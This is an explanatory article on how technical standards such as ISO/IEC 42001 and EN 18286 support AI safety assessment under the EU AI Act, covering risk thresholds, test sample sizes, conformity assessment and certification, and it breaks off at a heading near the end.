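# Technical standards for AI safety assessment and how national requirements use them

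## What a technical standard adds to a duty to assess AI safety

A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements or methods from a recognised body. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Manufacturers have long used standards to show that products such as boilers, cables and pacemakers are safe, and since the late 2010s standards bodies have also been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI safety assessment is a structured examination, by analysis, testing or audit, of whether an AI system or model could cause unacceptable harm. Legislators have reason to take an interest in standards because a growing number of laws require developers to carry out these assessments, but few of those laws contain a method.

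The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies its strictest rules short of a ban to high-risk AI systems, which are in categories such as recruitment or medical devices and must be assessed before sale or use. From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 9(8) will require the provider (whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name) to test the system before it reaches the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The article does not specify any metrics or thresholds.

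A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to decide what to test, such as how often the software ranks a good candidate too low, how far scores differ between women and men, or how easily an applicant can manipulate the ranking with hidden text in a CV. It has to decide whether to test on old applications, invented ones or in a live trial. It also has to decide how many cases to test, what result is good enough, and who will check the work. Two honest companies could answer these questions differently and both believe that they had complied with a duty to assess safety.

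Nobody can verify a probabilistic threshold without knowing the number of test cases. If the software makes a given serious error with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent test cases without making that error is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 percent, the company needs 299 cases without an error, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is at most 0.05. If it allows one error, it needs 473 cases. For a limit of 0.1 percent and no errors, it needs about 3,000. Article 9 leaves the limit, the confidence level and the number of cases to the provider. It also requires that the risk remaining after all safety measures be "judged to be acceptable", but gives no scale for that judgement.

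*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes a specification that the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote for tests that diagnose conditions like HIV or SARS-CoV-2. The specification sets the number of experiments, whether a layperson or an expert should administer the test, the metrics to record and the thresholds to exceed. As of early 2024, Pouget and Zuhdi had found no AI standard with comparable detail.

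### Four kinds of standard

How much of this gap a standard can fill depends on its kind. Many real documents combine two or more of the kinds below.

| Kind of standard | What it fixes | Open questions it can answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | The meaning of words | None alone, though every answer depends on it | ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary of conformity assessment |
| Management system | How an organisation runs its processes | Who in the company decides, when, and with what records | ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation |
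| Product requirement | What the product must achieve | What to test and what result suffices | The thresholds that a diagnostic test must exceed |
| Test method | How to measure a property | How to test and with how many cases | The number of experiments on a diagnostic test, and who administers it |

Definitions affect what an assessment covers. In the AI Act, "risk" means the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of Commission slides, contrasts this with another definition, the effect of uncertainty on an expected result, which covers outcomes that are better than expected as well as worse. A company using the wider definition could fill its risk register with threats to its own sales and still leave out the harm to a rejected applicant.

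ISO's *Annex SL Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021) gives all such standards the same clause numbers, titles and core text, so a company that already runs one management system can add another without starting afresh. A standard of this kind can require the company to set its thresholds before testing, record who approved them and revisit them after an incident. An auditor can check all of that without judging whether the thresholds are any good. Two companies with applicant-ranking software could both conform even if one tolerated an error in every ten cases and the other an error in every thousand.

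Product requirements must meet stricter criteria. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), the two organisations behind most of the standards in this field, committees are to describe performance instead of design wherever possible. For example, a standard would specify the loads a table must withstand instead of requiring four wooden legs. Committees should normally prefer tests on the finished product to rules about its manufacture. Every requirement must be objectively verifiable, and the rules ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong", so "judged to be acceptable" could not serve as a requirement in an international standard. The rules also forbid committees to specify a product's reliability if no known test could verify the claim in a reasonably short time.

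Where a test method suits several types of product, the same rules call for a separate document on the method, to which the product standards then refer. This avoids repeating the method in each standard, but it means that a company can follow a test method exactly and still lack an agreed acceptance threshold for judging the result. An acceptance threshold is the result a system must reach, or the level of risk it must not exceed, to pass.

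For AI, committees have found processes easier to standardise than thresholds, and Pouget and Zuhdi give two reasons. First, engineers can check ordinary software component by component, but they have to judge most machine learning systems by testing their behaviour, and good test results are weak evidence of how a system will behave in new situations. Second, committee members at the European standards bodies were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the mandate to interpret the law. Consumer and civil rights groups agreed with them. Better research may make AI systems easier to test, but it will not settle how large a gap between groups a society should accept. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the European Commission set such limits itself. It might decide, for instance, that a consistent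 20 percent gap in job evaluation scores between protected groups calls for further investigation, and set a much lower limit for access to medical care.

### Requirements, recommendations and who checks them

The verb in a standard's sentence shows how binding it is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee considers particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" marks a permission. KAN (2015), a German body for occupational safety in standardisation, warned committees to choose between these verbs carefully, since a loose choice leaves users unsure what they have to do. The choice also matters legally, because an inspector cannot fail a company against a document that contains only recommendations. The Commission's 2024 slides list "focus on guidance – limited requirements"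 among the weaknesses of the international standards on AI risk and AI management, measured against the AI Act.

Conformity assessment means showing that requirements are met. The vocabulary in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies it by who does the assessing. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a customer or a government purchasing office does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant the provider hires and controls still counts as first-party, so an audit called "external" may not be independent.

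The same vocabulary distinguishes three statements that people often confuse. A declaration is a statement in which a provider vouches for its own product. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation, product or process meets a standard. Accreditation is an authoritative body's confirmation that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of assessment. An accredited certifier may therefore issue a sound certificate for a company's management system without making a finding about any of the company's products. None of these statements is a legal guarantee by itself.

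The law usually determines who assesses an AI system, but a technical standard can affect this as well as how the assessment is done. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that for most of the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. The provider of a biometric system may choose between assessing it itself and using a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated, if it has fully applied the relevant European standards. It must use a notified body if it has applied the standards only in part, or if they do not exist and the Commission has issued no specification in their place.

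### The bodies that write the standards

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies, which take part in the technical committees that draft the standards. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes the international AI standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report* (2023) states that standards bodies develop standards, while regulators define and apply the rules and use standards to support them.

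Europe has its own standards bodies, with CEN covering most fields, CENELEC electrical engineering and ETSI telecommunications. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. According to the European Commission, its experts come from industry, civil society and academia and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft the standards.

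The Vienna Agreement is one of two agreements that keep the European and international bodies from doing the same work twice. ISO and CEN signed it in 1991 and use it to plan new projects jointly. CEN-CENELEC give priority to ISO's work only if the international standard meets European legal and market needs and companies outside Europe also use it. The two sides issued new guidelines for the agreement in April 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement* (2026), a webinar for the officers who run the technical committees, has a separate part on standards that support EU law.

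The Frankfurt Agreement of October 2016 serves the same purpose for IEC and CENELEC, and renews a partnership that also dates from the 1990s. The two organisations vote on a draft in parallel, and if the vote is positive, IEC publishes the international standard and CENELEC ratifies the European one. If IEC declines a project, CENELEC develops it alone and keeps IEC informed. SESEC's *Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements* reports that close to 80 percent of CENELEC standards are identical to IEC texts or based on them. That figure is a poor guide to AI, where standards have to cover discrimination and privacy, because it comes from electrical engineering, where a safe voltage is much the same everywhere.

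### How a law can use a standard

Legislators have at least five ways to give a standard legal effect.

Lawmakers can copy a standard's text into the law. Everyone can then read the rule without buying the standard, but the wording in the law stays the same until the legislature amends it, even if the standards committee revises the standard.

Regulations can require a standard by name. *References to standards in regulations*, from the Croatian standards body HZN, describes several kinds of reference. A dated reference points to one edition, an undated reference to whichever edition is current, and a general reference to a whole group of standards. Each may be exclusive, meaning the standard is the only way to comply, or indicative, meaning it is one of several ways. HZN argues that with references, technical progress requires a new standard rather than a new regulation. But if a reference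 is undated and exclusive, a committee outside the legislature can change what the law requires.

Lawmakers can attach a presumption of conformity to a technical standard, as the EU does. This means that anyone who follows the standard is assumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The process starts when the European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that supports a particular EU law. For the AI Act, it has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Once the standards committee has finished, the Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This step, called citation, gives the standard its legal effect.

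A harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited, although many people assume it does so from the start. Adam Leon Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the European bodies could in theory adopt a blank or incorrect text, and that it would be just another European standard until it was cited. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only as far as the standard covers the legal requirements. Within that range, the burden of proof shifts to the authority, which has to disprove conformity if it doubts the product.

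A provider may ignore the cited standard and use another one, or its own internal specification, but it must then show in its documentation how its chosen alternative satisfies the law. The EU's standards are therefore legally voluntary but hard to do without. The legislature acknowledged this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to delays in both standards and national arrangements for supervision. The regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

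A statute can also give a developer a defence in court against a claim or penalty if it shows that it followed a recognised standard. The developer bears the burden of proof, and it learns whether its evidence was good enough only after something has gone wrong.

The lightest way for legislators to use technical standards is to require developers to publish which ones they follow, and how, without prescribing any. A developer can then use a weak method as long as it discloses this publicly. The effect depends on whether customers, journalists or regulators read the disclosure and can tell a demanding standard from an easy one.

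### Adopting, adapting and drafting separately

A country that wants to use an international standard also has to decide how much of the text to keep. In an identical adoption, the national or regional body publishes the international text unchanged, apart from changes such as a new cover and foreword or a translation. In a modified adoption, it changes some of the technical content and states what it has changed. In separate drafting, a committee writes its own document, with or without material from the international one. For comparing countries, "adopting" a standard means taking it over unchanged, while "adapting" it means making stated changes or writing a separate standard that borrows from it.

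A company that sells in two countries can meet both national standards with the same tests if the adoption is identical. If the adoption is modified, the company can look up the list of changes and do the extra work. If the countries use separate documents, someone first has to draw up a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one text to those of the other, and some requirements may have no match.

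In their drafting rules, ISO and IEC tell committees to write every standard so that a country can adopt it without change, to include only what is suitable for international acceptance, and to leave out legal requirements. The resulting text cannot follow the wording of any single statute, but an annex can partly make up for this. When the European Commission cites a harmonised standard, an annex maps the AI Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, and an international standard can have such an annex too. The annex cannot, however, supply clauses that the standard lacks. The Commission says it prefers international standards where they fit, but it judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires of providers, meaning the policies, procedures and records by which they ensure that their products meet the Act's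 requirements. It therefore asked for a separate European quality management standard, which became EN 18286.

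## ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international management system standard for AI. SC 42 wrote it, and ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. Organisations of any size or sector can use it, whether they develop AI or only buy it. Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and IBM have obtained certification to it, but the European Commission wanted a different standard for the AI Act.

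The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits them into 159 obligations that an auditor can check one at a time. The clauses follow a plan-do-check-act cycle, in which a company plans its safeguards, puts them into practice, checks whether they work, and corrects those that do not.

| Clause | Stage | What the organisation must do | What it decides for itself |
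|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Plan | Determine its role and the boundaries of the management system | Which products and departments to include |
| 5 Leadership | Plan | Have top management set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Most of the policy's content |
| 6 Planning | Plan | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess impacts, set objectives | How much risk is acceptable |
| 7 Support | Do | Provide resources, competent staff and records | How many people, with what training |
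| 8 Operation | Do | Carry out the planned assessments and treatments | Test methods and intervals |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Check | Monitor results, audit itself, hold management reviews | Which metrics to track |
| 10 Improvement | Act | Correct failures and deal with their causes | The remedy |

### One risk, from planning to correction

Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chatbot, built on another company's language model, to answer questions about orders and deliveries. Customers also ask it about medicines. A woman on a blood thinner asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain, and the chatbot says yes, although the combination can cause serious bleeding.

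Under clause 4, the pharmacy determines its role. It is a customer of the model's developer and provides the chatbot to the public. It then decides what its management system covers. If it leaves out the chatbot, none of the later steps apply to the chatbot. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and puts someone in charge.

Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) requires criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". Suppose the pharmacy sets its acceptance threshold at no more than one dangerous answer per 1,000 medical questions. The standard gives no value for this threshold and no formula for calculating one, only a note that refers to two other documents for things to consider. The pharmacy can even choose its definition of risk. The standard defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty,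 but another note allows the pharmacy to use the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51 instead, which is about harm.

The AI system impact assessment comes last in the numbering, as clause 6.1.4, but the company must consider its results in the risk assessment. The company must assess how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and document the result. The pharmacy intended its chatbot for delivery questions, but it was foreseeable that customers would also ask about drugs. A wrong answer could do more harm to some of them, such as people with kidney disease or people who take several medicines. In safety-critical settings, the company can choose to require a dedicated safety assessment as well.

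The risk assessment in clause 6.1.2 requires the company to assess the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimate a realistic likelihood where applicable, and compare the resulting level of risk with its criteria. The process must give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. The pharmacy puts 2,000 medical questions to the chatbot, and its pharmacists judge six of the answers dangerous. That rate of 0.3 percent is three times the limit, so the risk needs treatment.

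Under clause 6.1.3, the pharmacy chooses its controls, which are measures that change a risk. It decides to pass all questions about doses and drug combinations to a human pharmacist, to test every new version before release, and to require the model's developer to give notice of changes. It must then compare this list with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked a necessary control. Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives. According to the training site RiskProfs, the topics include AI policies, the division of responsibilities, data handling, transparency and dealings with outside suppliers. While reviewing the transparency controls, the pharmacy might notice that it never tells customers what the chatbot is for.

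A company must compare its controls with Annex A, but it may leave some of the listed controls out and add others of its own. It must then produce a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The pharmacy, for example, could exclude a control on acquiring training data because it does not train the model. Designated managers must also approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk, so there will be a record of who did so if the chatbot later injures someone.

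Clause 8 requires the company to do all this and to repeat the assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. With its new controls in place, the pharmacy tries 3,000 fresh questions and gets no dangerous answers. That is roughly the result needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate of dangerous answers is below the 0.1 percent limit. The standard does not set a number of test cases, but an auditor could still object that 100 questions are too few to give a "valid" result against so strict a limit.

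Clause 9 requires monitoring, but the company again chooses what to measure. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, applied the standard to an assistant built on a large language model. The company first mapped the requirements to its existing management systems, such as the one for information security, and then devised its own metrics for the assistant as a starting point for further safety measures. If a customer at the pharmacy complained about a bad answer, clause 10 would require the staff to correct the fault, look for its cause and prevent a recurrence.

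### The missing threshold

Now suppose a rival pharmacy has the same chatbot, with the same error rate of 0.3 percent, but sets its limit at 1 percent. Its chatbot passes without any risk treatment, and both pharmacies can conform to ISO/IEC 42001. If customers ask the rival's chatbot 50,000 medical questions a year, it will give about 150 dangerous answers, whereas the stricter limit would allow 50.

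The standard does make a lax limit harder to defend. The rival has to write the limit down, consider how it affects customers and get a manager to accept the consequences. But it has to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so customers may never learn the limit.

A universal risk threshold would be hard to write because ISO/IEC 42001 has to cover systems as different as a film recommender and a surgical robot. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, observes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. A hospital that buys a chatbot can put a maximum error rate in the contract, and a medicines regulator can set one for a whole industry. The supplier's management system then has an external threshold to work towards, whereas the company would otherwise judge itself by its own limit.

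### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

Clause 6.1.4 takes up less than a page. SC 42 supplied the detail in a separate 39-page document, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). It covers when in a system's life to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible, how to analyse and report the results, and when to review them. It also lists what to document, including unintended uses, data quality, where and in what languages people will use the system, the people affected, and foreseeable failures and misuse. Its annexes contain a taxonomy of harms and benefits and a template.

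A pharmacy filling in the template would have to write something under "unintended uses", and it would be odd to leave out medical questions. The heading on languages might lead it to test the chatbot in Turkish or Polish as well as English. However, ISO/IEC 42005 is only guidance. One section covers impact scales and thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, but each organisation sets its own.

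### How certification works

Companies can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without being certified. Those that want a certificate hire a certification body, which follows the general rules for auditing management systems in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and, since July 2025, the additional rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, sets out both sets of rules in a checklist for the certifiers it assesses, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

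The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents, including the risk assessment and the AI policy, and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they examine whether the management system works in practice and whether the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They gather evidence by interviewing people, watching them work and reading records. At the pharmacy, they might ask to see the risk criteria and the test results, talk to the pharmacist who takes over the medical questions, and follow a few complaints from arrival to resolution. The rules do not require them to ask the chatbot any questions.

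Auditors see only a sample of the evidence. They must tell the client so at the closing meeting, mention the uncertainty this brings, and repeat the point in their report. If a company does the same work at several sites, the auditors may visit only some of them. They record each failure to meet a requirement as a major or minor nonconformity. Before issuing the certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it need only accept the client's plan to correct it. Anyone who took part in the audit cannot decide on the certificate.

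The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and for a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the initial audit covers every Annex A control in scope, while a surveillance audit often covers only a sample and takes about a third of the time, from two days to five or more. The certifier can also visit at short notice or unannounced after a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the management system fails persistently or seriously, or if the client refuses the regular audits.

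ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) adds rules that mostly concern the auditors' competence and independence. An auditor needs four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know about bias, data quality and impact assessment, and must be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, carry out their internal audits, or outsource the certification work.

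One year of AI work is limited experience for judging whether 3,000 test questions represent what patients ask. Technical experts may accompany and advise the auditors, which helps if the certifier chooses experts with relevant knowledge. A client may also withhold source code or raw data as confidential, and the certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it cannot, the audit may not go ahead until the client grants access.

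ISO/IEC 42006 also limits how far a company can narrow the scope of its certificate. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The pharmacy could leave its chatbot out of the certificate, but if it included the chatbot, it could hardly leave out the handling of medical questions.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company had a documented process for finding and treating AI risks, and that its staff followed it in the cases the auditors sampled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the pharmacy could not put a certification mark on its chatbot. NABCB's checklist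 notes that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) cautions that a certified company does not automatically comply with the AI Act. Some US state laws have nonetheless named the standard.

Surve and colleagues tried to measure the difference between conforming and being well protected. They created synthetic audit records for a company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles and scored each entry for conformity and for the maturity of the practice behind it, such as how well the company monitored and improved it. Of the entries, 89.9 percent conformed, but only 34.3 percent of those counted as high assurance. Under other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 percent. Because the records were synthetic, the percentages do not show how real certified companies perform, but they illustrate how an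 auditor can correctly pass a barely developed practice.

Customers also need to check what a certificate covers. Microsoft has one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and another, from the certifier Mastermind, for the models in Azure AI Foundry and for Microsoft Security Copilot. A customer cannot infer anything from either about Microsoft's other AI products. IBM obtained a certificate for its Granite models from the certifier Schellman, and reports that the process took less than three months and found no nonconformities. OpenAI lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its accreditations, and its management system covers its consumer and business products and models. Anthropic (2025) announced accredited certification of its AI management system in January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 existed.

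Intercom, which sells AI for customer service, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in *Building trust through responsible AI*. If the pharmacy bought its chatbot from a certified supplier like Intercom, it would know something about how the supplier manages risk, but it would still have to check how the chatbot answers questions about blood thinners.

No published study appears to show that certified organisations build safer AI systems. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites two empirical studies of companies that implemented the standard, one in logistics and one in clinical settings. The studies report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust, all of which can improve without a company's AI making fewer harmful errors.

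A proper test of whether certification reduces harm would compare the rate of harmful incidents at certified and uncertified companies with similar products, and allow for the likelihood that careful companies are keener to seek certification. The data for this are scarce. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that the United States has no standardised, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, whereas aviation has had mandatory incident reporting for years.

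### Paperwork, and products that change

Papakonstantinou and colleagues object to process-based governance in general because, in their view, knowing which steps a company took does not show how its system affected people. They argue that buyers who cannot tell a careful company from one that has only documented its intentions will not pay extra for care, so companies have little reason to do more than the minimum. They propose that independent bodies certify real-world outcomes instead. Applied to ISO/IEC 42001, the objection is that a pharmacy could keep immaculate records while running a dangerous chatbot.

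Defenders of the standard can reply that a test result applies only to the version tested. The developer of the underlying model may update it every few months, and each update can change how the chatbot answers medical questions. Some systems also keep learning in use, which the standard's introduction gives as a reason for special care. A product certificate issued in January might describe a system that no longer exists in June, while a company with a working process will have tested the June version too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make part of this argument themselves when they criticise pre-release evaluations for capturing a single moment in a system's life.

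The reply holds only if the company actually retests, and an auditor who comes once a year will see few of the updates. Clients must tell their certifier about major changes to the management system, but NABCB's checklist does not include a new version of the AI model among its examples. Retesting also repeats any mistake in the process, so the rival pharmacy could test every update against its limit of 1 percent and still release a dangerous chatbot each time.

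The two approaches can be combined. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certification scheme to use a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so assessors do not have to check the same things twice. The product scheme would supply the thresholds and tests, and the management system would make the company more likely to apply them to each new version. For AI, the thresholds and tests are most of what is missing.

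### The European draft

CEN and CENELEC are considering ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard under the name prEN ISO/IEC 42001, where "prEN" marks a draft. The draft, a JTC 21 project, reproduces the 2023 international text without technical changes. As of June 2026, CEN's catalogue entry for *Information technology - Artificial intelligence - Management system* showed that the draft had gone out on 20 November 2025 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. This stage was due to end on 19 July 2026, and publication was forecast for 11 January 2028.

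If the draft passes, the national members of CEN and CENELEC will have to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. Companies that already hold a certificate would have little to change. The adopted text would be an ordinary European standard that is not cited in the Official Journal, so following it would not give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. A provider of a high-risk AI system that wants this presumption for its quality management system will need to follow EN 18286 instead, once the Commission has cited it.

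## EN 18286, the quality management standard Europe wrote for its AI Act

EN 18286 is the European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have. JTC 21 drafted it at the European Commission's request. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI systems.

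### What Article 17 requires

Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, which the provider must document in written policies, procedures and instructions. The table matches these elements to the clauses of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out to national standards bodies for comment in October 2025.

| Article 17(1) | What the system must include | Clauses in the draft |
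|---|---|---|
| (a) | A strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment and later changes to the AI system | 4.4, 9.3 |
| (b) | Procedures for designing the AI system and checking the design | 8.3 |
| (c) | Quality control and quality assurance during development | 8.4 |
| (d) | Tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | 8.4 |
| (e) | The standards or other specifications that the provider will apply | 4.4 |
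| (f) | Data management, from collection to retention | 8.5 |
| (g) | The risk management system that Article 9 requires | 8.1 |
| (h) | Post-market monitoring, which means tracking the AI system after its release | 9.4 |
| (i) | Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, notified bodies, customers and others | 7.3 |
| (k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| (l) | Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
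| (m) | The responsibilities of managers and staff | 5.3 |

The article gives little detail on any of these. The company with the applicant-ranking software learns from point (d) that it needs test procedures and must decide how often to use them, but it doesn't learn what a good procedure contains. Even so, most of the list concerns the product: its design, tests, data, and what happens after a customer starts using it.

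### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

In a May 2024 webinar, European Commission staff compared the Act with two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk. They found four areas where the standards did not align with the Act.

One difference between the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 is in their objectives and terminology. The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and defines risk accordingly, while ISO/IEC 42001 also serves the organisation's own goals. "Quality" also has a special meaning in EU product law, where it means the level of safety and other public objectives that the legislation aims to achieve.

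Another was the focus on the organisation, with little about the product. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a webinar by the British standards body and certifier BSI, say that an auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 asks whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly. An auditor for EN 18286, they say, asks whether the provider's quality management system ensures that each AI system complies with the Act throughout its life.

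A third complaint is that these standards offer guidance more than requirements. This is true of ISO/IEC 23894 but less true of ISO/IEC 42001, whose main clauses contain many requirements, though it lets a company choose which of the listed controls to apply. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a standard for the AI Act must not leave that choice to the provider. For example, a company that could drop the control on testing could hardly claim that following the standard satisfied a law that requires tests.

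The last objection was that the international standards left technical gaps in their coverage of the Act's requirements. The slides do not itemise the gaps, but Naderi and colleagues find no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 to the Act's requirements for a compliance strategy, serious-incident reporting, or communication with authorities and notified bodies. BSI sells certification and would gain if its customers needed a second standard. But its staff are hardly exaggerating here, since SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for use worldwide and could not tailor it to the EU's authorities and deadlines.

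### Quality as compliance with the law

JTC 21 revised the October 2025 draft before the final vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the final scope, which adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems. Some clause numbers also changed. The clause numbers and wording below come from the October draft.

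CEN-CENELEC define quality in the draft as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality also includes what customers expect. Under the European definition, software that ranks job applicants would be of poor quality if it marked women down, even if recruiters loved it, and slow, ugly software could be of high quality if it met the law.

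Clause 4.4 requires the provider to identify the legal requirements for its AI systems and write a strategy for meeting them. For the product itself, the strategy must cover the Act's "essential requirements" on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

For each of these, the provider can use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification (a substitute issued by the Commission), some other standard, or its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of a fall-detector maker that develops its own method from an in-depth risk assessment. A provider that uses a cited standard covering a requirement in full only has to record this. Otherwise, it must supply objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. The applicant-ranking company would have to do this for almost everything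 about its product until the Commission cites more standards.

### Testing against a limit

The provider must next translate the law into features that engineers can build and check. Clause 8.3 requires these features to be complete, unambiguous, consistent with each other, and possible to verify or validate. For example, instead of "The software must be robust", which would not pass, the provider might write that hidden text in a CV may move a candidate more than five places in at most 1 percent of cases.

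Clause 8.4 distinguishes verification, which establishes that the system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification is adequate for the system's intended purpose. If the company specified that its software must agree with recruiters' past rankings 95 percent of the time, and the software does, it passes verification. But if those recruiters had favoured graduates of a few universities over better candidates, the specification was wrong for software meant to find good applicants, and the software should fail validation.

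CEN-CENELEC require documented plans for both verification and validation, with methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable" measures for accepting the results. Verification tests must also cover foreseeable misuse and be reproducible. The provider must complete validation before releasing the system and decide how often to repeat it afterwards.

The provider must therefore set an acceptance threshold but, as with ISO/IEC 42001, chooses its value. A lax threshold is harder to defend under EN 18286 because the provider has to derive its specifications from the Act. An auditor can therefore object that software is not robust enough to be lawful if hidden text works in 5 percent of cases. Without a number in a law or standard, the provider and auditor could still argue about this for a long time.

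### Suppliers and later changes

The applicant-ranking software may run on a language model from another company. Clause 9.2 requires the provider to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor and re-evaluate them, and carry out the checks needed to ensure that supplied components meet requirements. The provider must also ensure that these components "remain within the control" of its quality management system. A small software company cannot inspect how a large AI developer trains its models, but it can test each version of the model in its own product, refuse automatic updates, and switch suppliers if the results get worse.

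Under the Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under clause 9.3 of the standard, the provider needs a process for identifying and reviewing all changes, whether intended or not, and for acting on any new risk.

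Some AI systems change all the time, and a new assessment for each update would be impractical. The draft's answer is the pre-determined change, which the provider describes and tests in advance. Its technical documentation can set out:

- the expected changes in performance
- the steps for making each update, with test methods and limits
- the risks of each change and the cumulative effect of all of them

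The company could, for instance, plan to retrain its software every month on recent applications and release the new version only if it passes the same tests as the old one. If the company started selling the software for choosing whom to dismiss, such a plan would not help, because the software's intended purpose would have changed.

These rules partly address the worry that a certificate for a management system shows little about a product that keeps changing. The provider must be able to link each version on the market to its documentation and trace which customers have it, so an inspector can ask for the test results of the version current at the time of the visit.

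### After release

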